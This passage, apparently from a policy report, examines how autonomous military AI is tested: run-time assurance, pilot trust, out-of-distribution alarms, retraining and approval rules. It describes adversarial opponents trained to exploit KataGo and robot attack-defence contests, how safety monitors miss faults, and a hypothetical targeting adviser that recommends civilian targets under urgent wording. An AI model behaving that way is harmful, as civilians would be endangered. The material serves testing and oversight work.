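When *h* is large, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has nearly full control, but *λ* rises to 1 as *h* falls to 0, giving the fallback full control. Engineers choose *β* to set how early the system intervenes. For example, if they chose a value that split control equally at a margin of 500 feet, the fallback would have a quarter of the control at 1,000 feet.

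The testers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, then told a human pilot to try to fly through them, but the aircraft stayed within both. Guardrails passed all 14 tests in the series, which also covered map boundaries and load limits. However, the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which the system had no limit to prevent.

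These flights are better evidence for run-time assurance in general than for its use with AI, because Guardrails was supervising a person. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a test of a related system supervising a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The mathematical guarantee also holds for a simplified model of the aircraft with no wind. Singletary runs a company that develops such safety software, although the flight data show flaws as well as successes.

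DoD lists run-time assurance among the test methods in its 2025 autonomy guidebook. On an uncrewed aircraft, it would have to do more than it does on the X-62A, because no safety pilot is on board to take over. The fallback would have to keep the aircraft flying until the agent or a remote operator could resume control. In combat, a long level turn might keep the aircraft clear of the ground but make it an easy target.

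Run-time assurance works well for altitude because instruments can measure it and physics can predict it. But an agent could stay within all 200 of the X-62A's limits and still attack an unlawful target. A rule against firing on civilian aircraft would need a monitor that could recognise them. That monitor would probably depend on a learned classifier, whose errors testers would also have to measure. Engineers could instead block the weapon outside a marked area, but this would not protect an airliner that strayed into the area.

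### How researchers measured pilots' trust

ACE also aimed to find out whether pilots would trust an agent to dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Pilots would need to trust the agent enough to focus on other work, while still checking it for dangerous mistakes.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, looked for signs of trust in pilots' behaviour. In live-flight dogfight scenarios, nine pilots each monitored an agent that controlled their aircraft while they worked on a separate mission-management task. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked across to check on it, and their mental workload. They compared these measures with the pilots' own ratings of trust.

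The method can show that a pilot relies on an agent, but not whether that reliance is justified. Highland and colleagues left distinguishing appropriate trust from too much or too little for later work. To do so, researchers would need to know how often the agent was wrong and whether the pilots intervened when it was.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a later study partly funded by ACE, tested a system designed to guide pilots' attention. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres while the researchers simulated agents being in control. With the system, the pilots performed their other tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. The better performance and lower workload are clear gains, but higher trust is an improvement only if the agent is good enough to justify it, which an experiment with simulated control cannot establish.

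### From test jets to uncrewed aircraft

In a later X-62A project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and Test Pilot School students flew an AI agent that evades missiles, according to The Aviationist (2026). Lockheed said its engineers developed and tested updates in hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field. The company also used lessons from live flights to improve the agent. This addresses the mismatch that Shield AI described, at least for conditions the aircraft has already met.

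In June 2026 the US Air Force cleared the first of its uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft for production and awarded contracts to General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It also chose six companies for the mission autonomy software (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). As of September, it planned to have at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032, more than it had previously planned (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

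Weapons tests continued after the production decision. In September, images showed Anduril's YFQ-44A being checked for fit with air-to-ground weapons. Newdick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*, interprets this as a sign of a much broader strike role. If the Air Force adds that role, the dogfighting tests will be little help in judging it, because the software may have to handle vehicles and people on the ground.

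General Atomics' YFQ-42A then fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. It was the first of the new aircraft to fire one from an internal weapons bay, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 1 December 2026). Such a test can show that the missile leaves the bay safely and that the launch sequence works, but not whether the software would distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner, because there was no real aircraft to identify.

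A production contract commits the Air Force to buying aircraft but does not clear them for combat. No decision to field either model was publicly known by early December 2026. The approval process depends on who will select the targets. If a pilot in a crewed fighter selects them, and the Air Force intends no autonomous mode, the aircraft will count as semi-autonomous and will not need senior review, even if a learned agent does all the flying.

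## How can adaptability be required and tested?

The US directive requires weapons to function against adversaries who adapt, but it doesn't specify how to measure adaptability, or how well an agent copes with unfamiliar conditions and opponents. Testers could split this into three requirements: the agent's performance must decline gradually as conditions move away from its training, it must detect when it has left its operating envelope, and it must then stop or ask an operator. Testers can measure all three, but current methods of detecting unfamiliar conditions are too weak for a military to rely on them alone.

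### A target recogniser at a new angle

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop and test a system and the data it encounters in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. In covariate shift, a familiar object looks different, as when snow covers a tank. In semantic shift, an object belongs to no category the model has learned, such as a combine harvester shown to a model trained only on tanks and trucks. A good model can still label the snowy tank correctly, but it has no correct label for the harvester, so the only safe response is to leave the harvester unlabelled.

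A military example dates from 2021, according to Military Times. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recogniser. It worked well with its first sensor, which searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said its accuracy was perhaps 25 percent while its confidence was 90 percent, and he blamed the training data.

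The account of this case rests on one general's spoken remarks, with no test report, sample size or definition of accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether the program missed missiles or mistook other objects for them. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so any of them could have caused the drop. The remarks are reasonable evidence that the failure happened, but the 25 percent figure is not a useful estimate for any other recogniser.

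*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), from Navy and Air Force laboratories, reports a similar result in more detail. The researchers trained 50 copies of a network, identical except for their random starting weights, to recognise vehicles in radar images. The copies averaged 79 percent accuracy on real images taken from about 14 to 17 degrees above the horizontal, close to the training angle. At about 30 degrees they averaged 54 percent, and individual copies ranged from 11 to 96 percent.

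The 30-degree set contained only 114 images of two vehicle types, so these figures are rough. Still, the spread should concern testers, because networks with the same design and training data responded very differently to a new angle, even though they had all scored between 70 and 87 percent at the familiar angles.

### Three requirements that an agent can fail

The table gives a possible measure, test and pass criterion for each requirement. The numbers are illustrative, and officials would have to set the actual values for each weapon.

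| Requirement | Measure | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance declines gradually | Recognition rate and mistaken marks at each step away from training conditions | Repeat the same encounters with more and more snow, dust or jamming | No step lowers the recognition rate by more than 10 percentage points |
| The agent detects that it has left its envelope | Mistakes made without an alarm, and false alarms in normal conditions | Mix familiar and unfamiliar conditions that the developer has not seen | Outside the envelope, mistakes without an alarm in under 1% of encounters; inside it, false alarms in under 5% of searches |
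| The agent stops or asks | Attacks that go ahead after an alarm without an operator's approval | Trigger the alarm artificially at different moments, sometimes with the radio link cut | No such attack in 299 trials |

The service needs to set a minimum level of performance inside the envelope as well as a limit on the rate of decline. A recogniser that finds 30 percent of targets in the desert and 28 percent in snow declines little, but it misses most targets in both. Testers should also report results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately. *SULAND v2* (2026), a set of landmine images with separate test sets for the two conditions, notes that few studies of mine detection have reported results this way. Most published scores therefore don't show which detectors would work best on new ground.

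Testers also have to choose which conditions to change. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar target recognition, uses "adaptability" for coping with new targets, sensors and imaging conditions, and "robustness" for coping with changes in pose, clutter and jamming. A test plan needs to cover both, since an enemy can jam a munition and deploy a new vehicle on the same day. Testers can vary snow cover and jamming power along natural scales, but for new vehicles they can only compare one type with another.

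Stopping is the easiest requirement to test, because testers can trigger the alarm themselves without needing snow. The main difficulty is time. A munition whose final dive lasts 12 seconds will hit its target before it can break off if the alarm takes 8 seconds to sound and pulling out takes another 5. Asking an operator whether to continue takes even longer, and the enemy may be jamming the radio, so the munition should treat no reply as a refusal.

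### From desert to snow

Suppose a munition's recogniser learned to find troop carriers in the desert, and the service wants to use it where snow may fall. Testers show it 1,000 troop carriers and 1,000 civilian vehicles at each of five levels of snow cover. These are hypothetical results:

| Snow cover | Troop carriers recognised | Civilian vehicles wrongly marked | Wrong marks without an alarm |
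|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 940 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 910 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 850 | 20 | 4 |
| 75% | 580 | 110 | 40 |
| 100% | 410 | 200 | 60 |

The recognition rate falls by 3 percentage points at the first step, 6 at the second and 27 at the third, so the recogniser fails the requirement for gradual decline. A tester who tried only bare desert and half cover would have missed the steep drop, which comes later.

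If the service allows wrong marks on at most 1 percent of civilian vehicles, it can approve the munition for up to 25 percent snow cover. In a test of 1,000 independent encounters, the recogniser meets that limit at 95 percent confidence only if it makes four or fewer mistakes. At 50 percent cover it makes 20 mistakes, too many to be inside the envelope, but the alarm catches 16 of them, so the munition also passes the detection requirement there. It fails at 75 and 100 percent cover.

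The requirement counts mistakes made without an alarm because a high overall alarm rate can hide them. In full snow, for example, the alarm might sound in 900 of the 1,000 encounters with civilian vehicles but fail to sound for 60 of the 200 vehicles that the agent marks wrongly, perhaps because a bus half-buried in snow resembles the troop carriers in the training images.

Suppose the munition breaks off in time after 133 of the 140 wrong marks that trigger an alarm. It would then attack 67 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles, down from 200 without an alarm but still almost seven times the limit. It would also fail the requirement to stop, because it did not break off in time after the other seven alarms. The service would have to keep the munition out of heavy snow by other means, such as a rule against launching when heavy snow is forecast.

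The alarm must also stay quiet in normal conditions. A munition that checks its surroundings once a second during a 40-minute search makes 2,400 checks. If each check independently had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 91 percent of searches would include at least one. Reducing that share to 5 percent would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 47,000 checks. Successive images are similar, so the real share would be somewhat lower. Engineers could reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row, but the munition would then react later.

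### How well do the alarms work?

Methods for raising such an alarm are called out-of-distribution detection methods. Most give each input a score and raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some measure how far the network's internal representation of the input is from its representations of the training examples. Others measure how uncertain the network's predicted label is.

Li and colleagues argue that scores based on a network's internal representations or its uncertainty do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal representations could be used to detect that pictures of dogs were new. The detector did barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Uncertainty has a similar weakness, since a network can be unsure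 about a familiar but ambiguous picture and confident about an unfamiliar one.

When Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images, detectors based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 models and several sets of images. This would be poor performance for a munition, because the detector would falsely flag one familiar image in 20 and still miss most unfamiliar ones.

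A detector that correctly flags unfamiliar images may still not predict a network's mistakes. One of the radar networks that Rainey and colleagues trained classified 91 percent of a set of simulated images correctly, although the detector flagged 92 percent of them as foreign. At the 30-degree angle, the detector flagged most images for two other networks, but one was right 81 percent of the time and the other 26 percent. A munition that stopped at every flag would give up many good attacks, and an operator could not tell from the flags which network to distrust.

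The scores also do not show what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that common detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar images well on standard tests, but give very similar scores to different kinds of unfamiliar image. An operator who receives an alarm may therefore not learn whether the cause is snow, which will last, or a smudge on the lens.

A service that plans to use an agent in snow still needs to test it in snow, because methods of predicting accuracy in new conditions may not work there. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods, using 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of images that differed from the training data. The methods worked for some differences, such as artificial corruption of the images, but not for all kinds of complex real-world change.

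Learned controllers raise a further difficulty, because each action changes what the controller's sensors receive next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine faults and scored how well each detector separated faulty moments from normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. These are the best scores for four of the faults:

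| Fault | Best detector's score |
|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 |
| A stuck engine control | 0.92 |
| Delayed sensor data | 0.70 |
| A main engine that responds differently | 0.64 |

The detector with the best average score was slow. After the fault began, it took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, and it never raised one for the altered main engine. Its threshold was set high to avoid false alarms. Another detector had a slightly lower average score but needed only 49 steps.

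These results suggest that crude jamming, which fills a sensor with noise, may be easier to detect than an attack that slightly delays the data. This is only an inference from a simple simulation, and Mittag and colleagues did not jam a real drone. Official guidance offers little help with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because the Department of Defense left a fuller discussion of that method to later editions of its AI guidebook.

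### Opponents that train against the agent

The clearest experiments on opponents that search for an agent's weaknesses come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could run that copy on any position but had no access to its weights.

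Wang and colleagues first trained an opponent that beat the Go program KataGo by tricking it into ending the game early, but this worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. They added a rule that blocked the trick, then trained a new opponent. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting, and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

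The opponent played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A human expert learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack then almost stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), researchers tested that defence after more training, along with two others:

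| Defence | Success of a newly trained attack |
|---|---|
| More training on positions from known attacks | 56% at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 81% at 512 positions per move, but 4% at 4,096; a different attack won 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

The defences did help, since most of the new attacks needed more computing power or won less often. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. But the opponent that won 81 percent of its games needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

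*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a later, similar contest in which AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a driving robot and a humanoid robot over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and some failures persisted despite the changes. Each robot had only one run, so the study can't show how often this would happen.

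A military should therefore test an agent against opponents that train specifically to beat it, as well as against a list of known tricks. For example, it could give an independent team a copy of the agent and a tenth of the computing power that the developer used. The agent would pass if the team's best attack succeeded in fewer than 5 percent of fresh trials. Each of the defended Go programs would have failed a test with that limit at some of its search settings. The military could also run searches that need less computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which looks for situations where an agent fails and does not require training a new opponent.

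Such a test may be harsher than war, because an enemy rarely gets to fight the same munition thousands of times, but one who recovers an intact munition might copy its software and practise against the copy. A Go program should also be relatively easy to defend, since each player has a limited set of legal moves and KataGo is far stronger than any human. An enemy in the field can use smoke, decoys, civilian vehicles or anything else at hand.

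### Narrow envelopes or broad training?

An agent with more freedom can cope with more situations but is harder to predict. Suppose one munition is only allowed to fly fixed lines over a marked area and must break off when its alarm sounds. Testers have few behaviours to check, but an enemy can defeat it with a smoke pot. A second munition is allowed to choose its own route and wait behind a hill until the smoke clears. It will find more targets, but testers will have to consider many more places it might go and vehicles it might meet.

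Supporters of narrow envelopes can point to the weak alarms and to the Go results, in which a fault that an amateur would have avoided went unnoticed through years of superhuman play. Narrow limits also make testing practical, because testers have far fewer combinations of conditions to cover. Officers can enforce many of the limits with a map and a weather report, without relying on the agent to detect anything.

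A narrow system's output is also easier for people to check. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*) that people still have a fairly good intuition for what the results should look like in restricted uses. Another way to narrow an agent's role is to limit its decisions instead of its surroundings. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said an operator always makes the final decision to strike.

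The best argument for broad training is that an enemy will not keep to the conditions an agent was prepared for. Variety in training can help a great deal. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 for locating and identifying ordinary vehicles, but only 56.8 for camouflaged ones. Using an image generator to add camouflage to training pictures raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, with no loss on ordinary ones. Even drawing black bars across the pictures raised the camouflage score to 62.6.

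Rainey and colleagues trained their radar networks on simulated images, and adding heavy noise to those images raised accuracy on real ones from 11–26 percent to 73–92 percent. They chose the amount of noise using the same real images, so the gain may be smaller on others. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used generated aerial images to prepare vehicle detectors for new regions, which improved results by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original region alone.

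Broad training needs varied data, which militaries often lack. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes that pictures of military vehicles show less varied surroundings than pictures of dogs, and one of its military datasets comes from only two sites, in France and Norway. Generated images can fill only some of the gaps. Stein and colleagues found that their image generator reproduced foliage and nets well, but not multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. When they tuned the generator for multi-spectral camouflage and used more of its pictures, the detector improved on that type, but its overall score on camouflaged vehicles fell from 69.9 to 64.9.

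Training an agent in many environments also doesn't show that it will work in all of them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing.

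A military can train an agent broadly and still approve it only for the conditions in which testers have measured it. Broad training makes the agent less likely to fail suddenly near the limits of those conditions, and narrow approval doesn't go beyond the evidence. The two sides would still disagree about what the agent should do when an enemy forces it outside those limits. A munition can break off its attack and lose only one target, but a ship's missile defence may have to keep firing in untested conditions because the ship could be lost if it stops.

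## When an approved agent changes, does the approval still hold?

When engineers retrain an agent to cope with a new countermeasure, it is no longer quite the agent that officials approved. Under the US directive, the approval still holds unless the change is substantial and takes the weapon outside the scope of its senior review, but the directive doesn't define "substantial". Small repairs and new kinds of target are fairly easy to classify. Retraining is harder to classify, and learned agents need it regularly.

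### The rule on modified weapons

Under the Department of Defense directive, the service must obtain both senior approvals again if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved".

Whether the approval still holds therefore depends largely on how officials worded it. If they approved a munition for attacking "armoured vehicles in desert", engineers could retrain it to recognise another troop carrier and stay within scope, but they couldn't if the approval covered only two named vehicle models. This gives a service a reason to ask for broad wording, even though broad approvals are harder to support with tests. The approvals are not public, so outsiders can't tell how broad they are.

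The rules on testing apply more broadly than the rule on senior review. After initial operational testing, any change must undergo appropriate checks to ensure that it has not degraded "critical safety features", even in a weapon that never needed senior review. Testers must also look for new operating states. An operating state is the weapon's status, such as searching, tracking or diving. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of each new state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

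This approach suits a programmed controller, because its engineers can list the states and the conditions for moving between them. Retraining a target recogniser adds no states, so the munition still searches, tracks and dives, but it may start tracking buses. The directive does not make clear whether that counts as a change in how the weapon moves between states or only in what it recognises as a target.

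### Four changes to one munition

The size of a code change is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a programming error lets a munition search for troop carriers for 41 minutes instead of 40, and an engineer fixes it by correcting one line. The munition now does what officials thought it did when they approved it, so it needs a test of the time limit and related safety features but no new senior review. Changing the threshold of the alarm for unfamiliar conditions also takes one line, but it could double the number of buses the munition attacks.

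Retraining is harder to classify. Suppose the enemy covers its troop carriers with a new kind of netting, and engineers retrain the recogniser on 2,000 battlefield images of it. The code and network design stay the same, but retraining may adjust every weight. The directive doesn't specify whether "algorithms" includes the weights. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025), Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, considers worries about changed weights valid but often overstated, because modifying individual weights does not fundamentally alter an algorithm's behaviour. He is right about single weights, but retraining changes many at once. Two networks with the same design but different weights can behave very differently, as Rainey and colleagues showed with their radar networks.

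If officials did not expect netting as a countermeasure when they approved the munition, the retrained version could need new senior review on two grounds. The unmodified munition copes worse with the netting but might need no new review, because the rule covers "modified versions" of approved weapons. Kwik reads the rule as meant to respond to changes in operations as well. The directive does require services to monitor the battlefield for changes that call for more testing, but that testing is not a new decision by senior officials.

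The case for a new review is strongest when the model is replaced. If engineers swap the recogniser for another company's network, the algorithm has clearly changed, and the old test results are for a different product. A service could still argue that the new network does the same job within the same operating envelope and so stays within scope. The service could replace the language model in a planning tool outside the directive without any senior review.

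Some agents learn online, which means they keep adjusting their weights from what they encounter in use, without an engineer's involvement. Officials might have approved the learning process, in which case the approval could still cover later versions, or they might have approved only the weights that testers examined. No clause in the directive settles this. Small changes can also accumulate. If learning altered an agent's response to 0.5 percent of vehicles each day, no single day's change would look substantial, but after 60 days the agent might respond differently to as many as 30 percent. Test evidence also goes out of date for an agent with a lasting memory, even if its weights stay fixed.

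### Weeks at the front, months on the range

The war in Ukraine shows how little time a military may have to test a change. In written testimony to the US Congress in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that a new weapon there was at its most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures emerged, and that a radio lasted about three months before it needed reprogramming or replacement. He cited Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell whose success rate fell from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks as Russian forces adapted their jamming.

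These figures come from one expert and cover radios and shells, not drone software releases. But drones depend on the same radio links and satellite signals, so their makers face the same pressure to change frequencies, navigation software and target recognition within weeks.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that earlier command software received upgrades in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. He expects AI updates "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

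Supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 percent takes 299 flights without a failure. At 20 flights a day, that is 15 days, which would use up the two weeks in which a new weapon works best. Repeating those flights for all 20 combinations of conditions in the munition's narrowed envelope would take about ten months, during which its radio would need replacing three times. Even if no time is needed for bad weather, analysis or approval, a military that updates its drones every few weeks cannot repeat the full set of tests after each update.

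### Frozen models and regression tests

The simplest answer is to freeze the model's weights until officials approve another version. Testers then know that a stored munition has the same model as the one they tested. Freezing also prevents online learning, though the agent can still collect data in use for engineers to retrain the model elsewhere. However, a frozen agent can't adapt when the enemy changes tactics.

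When engineers release a new version, testers can run it on the cases the old version has already faced. In these regression tests, a computer can replay thousands of recorded encounters overnight. Testers need to compare the results case by case as well as in total. Suppose the old version wrongly marked 10 of 1,000 civilian vehicles and the new one wrongly marks 8. The new version may have corrected 7 of the old mistakes and made 5 new ones. If all 5 new mistakes involve ambulances, testers who compare only the totals will miss a serious problem.

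The improvement may also be due to chance. If the two versions performed equally well, 12 changed results would split 7 to 5 or more unevenly about 77 percent of the time. A replay also tests only recorded situations, so it can show that the munition still recognises last month's buses, but not how it will respond to a vehicle that arrived this week.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem with software that improves as it receives more data. Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan. For AI devices, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and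 the device keeps its intended use.

A plan for the munition might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Hypothetical terms |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | Monthly retraining on new images of the two approved vehicle types, with the same network design |
| Test for each version | At most 4 wrong marks on 1,000 civilian vehicles that the developer has not seen, and none on ambulances |
| Release | Government testers confirm the result, and units keep the previous version |
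| Changes that need new review | New targets or regions, a different network design, or a change to the alarm threshold or search time |

US policy doesn't mention such plans, but its wording seems to allow them. If senior officials approved a range of future changes, their approval would cover any version within that range. They would be judging the updating method as well as the first version, so they would need evidence that the method works. The developer could provide it by retraining an older recogniser several times and showing that the tests catch bad versions.

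Repeated testing increases the chance that a bad version will be approved. If each test gives a bad version a 5 percent chance of passing, and engineers submit 12 bad versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46 percent. Testers also need new images for each round, because engineers who learn which images caused a failure will adjust the agent to handle those images.

The comparison with medicine is weaker in two ways. A hospital can often check a diagnosis later, for example against a tissue sample, but a munition destroys itself and may destroy the evidence of what it hit. The FDA is also separate from the companies it regulates, while the Pentagon would approve its own weapons. Advance approval would therefore work best for routine changes that testers can check on recorded data, such as updating an agent to recognize a familiar vehicle in new camouflage.

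### Staged fielding and approvals that expire

A service can also send an update to a few units first, which catches serious faults quickly. If a fault affects one flight in five, 20 flights have about a 99 percent chance of revealing it. But they have about an 82 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one flight in 100. People near those first flights would also be at risk from any fault in the update.

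Engineers can reduce that risk on reusable drones by running the new version alongside the old one, without letting it control anything, and comparing what the two would have done. Shanahan suggested training people in combat units to test AI, because updates can't always go back to a central facility "in the heat of war". These testers could compare versions the same day, but they would serve under commanders who want the update.

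Approvals could also expire, though the directive sets no expiry date for a weapon's senior approval. The White House ordered a yearly review, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, but it covers the policy and not each weapon approved under it. A calendar date would be a crude limit, since a munition in storage may change little in three years while one at the front goes through ten versions. An approval could instead lapse after a set number of updates or when the enemy adopts a new countermeasure. The service would need to decide beforehand what happens when an approval lapses. Limiting the munition to open desert, for example, would be less disruptive than withdrawing it in the middle of a battle.

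### Iterative Assessment

Under all these options, the reason to repeat a review is a change in the weapon or its surroundings. Kwik points out that an approval can also become unsound when neither has changed, because people have learned something new about the weapon. Most rules on repeating a review would not cover this case.

Kwik gives two hypothetical cases in which a system passed review with a fault already present. In one, several platoons use autonomous drones for a month, and the drones kill local civilians because the recogniser misclassifies a traditional clothing pattern seen from a certain angle. Testers had checked regional clothing but not that angle. In the other, officers under pressure type urgent messages to a language-model targeting adviser, which then favours speed over accuracy and recommends civilian targets.

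Kwik proposes a framework called Iterative Assessment, which has one part for reviewers and one for commanders. Reviewers treat every legal approval as provisional. They keep collecting data after fielding, revise their findings as evidence arrives, and can impose restrictions immediately. They might forbid using the drones in regions where people wear such patterns, and they might revoke the targeting adviser's approval.

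Institutions may take longer than a month to do this, so commanders have to act sooner. They monitor harm to civilians after each attack and share reports with other units and with their superiors. Pooling these reports matters because a single mistake can look like bad luck. Suppose testers measured a mistake rate of 0.2 percent, and 12 platoons each fly 50 missions. Each platoon has about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistake, so one report would not be very surprising. But if six platoons each report a mistake, the total is six when about one was expected. At the measured rate, chance would produce that many in fewer than one in 600 operations of this size.

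Commanders can then respond before anyone knows the cause. Kwik would accept a commander's decision to stop using the drones, to use them only after checking that no local civilians were nearby, or to keep them for defence in places without civilians. But it would be unreasonable to launch just because nobody was wearing distinctive clothing, since the reports at that stage would show only that local civilians were at risk. Kwik would suspend the targeting adviser at once. Even if engineers traced the fault to urgent wording, Kwik would favour taking the system out of service for extensive tests, because a model affected by urgent wording may also be affected by angry or desperate wording.

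Kwik presents this non-binding framework as best practice and continuing review as a recommendation for future law, because Article 36 refers only to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. Under existing law, however, commanders must take precautions against foreseeable harm to civilians, so continuing as before could be unlawful once a pattern is known from reports.

This gives commanders a reason not to look for mistakes, since those who never look have fewer foreseeable risks to answer for. Kwik assumes that militaries act in good faith and admits that tracking harm after every attack takes people and surveillance aircraft from other work. Kwik also cites research by Hathaway and Khan that found US assessments after attacks had incomplete data and too few resources. A military could make monitoring easier by requiring agents to log their inputs and outputs, but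 if a drone classifies a farmer as a fighter, the log won't show the mistake, and someone still has to find out who died.

### Thirty days for a new model

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its AI office to arrange deliveries so it can deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release. The department also made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

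The January memorandum doesn't abolish testing, but it lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and it lets a monthly Barrier Removal Board waive requirements not set by statute. The board can't waive operational testing of the largest weapons programmes, because Congress requires it by law. It is unclear whether the board could waive the testing rules in the autonomous weapons directive, which are department policy. The department also told its staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which presumably means models that do not fully behave as their users intend.

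The June memorandum from the White House gives testing more weight, calling for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across national security agencies. It also directs the agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor therefore shouldn't be able to replace the model behind a planning tool without approval. But the memorandum doesn't define a material change, and neither document sets a test that a new model must pass within the 30 days.

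In a month, at 20 flights a day, testers could fly 600 times, enough to check an average failure rate but only a tenth of what the narrowed envelope requires. They could put a planning tool through far more scenarios in software. The number of versions to test may also grow, because programmers who write code faster with AI will probably send testers more changes. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's guidance took effect on 8 September.

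### Does testing an update cost lives?

Supporters of fast fielding argue that delay also kills people, because soldiers may die while testers finish checking an update that would restore their jammed drones. Shanahan partly agrees, warning that AI goes stale without regular updates and can become worse than no AI. But Shanahan also considers it risky to rush systems out for fear of losing to China, because troops would then discover on the battlefield that the systems do not work as intended. A faulty update can reach every drone in a fleet at once, whereas a soldier's mistake usually affects only one unit.

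The two risks can be compared. Testing for *t* days costs *t* × *c* lives, where *c* is the number lost each day without the update. It saves *q* × *h* lives, where *q* is the chance that the tests catch a serious fault and *h* is the number of people the fault would otherwise kill. Suppose that *h* is 20, that 15 days of tests have a 10 percent chance of catching such a fault, and that three days of well-chosen tests have a 5 percent chance:

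| Lives lost per day of delay | Net lives saved by 15 days of tests | Net lives saved by 3 days of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

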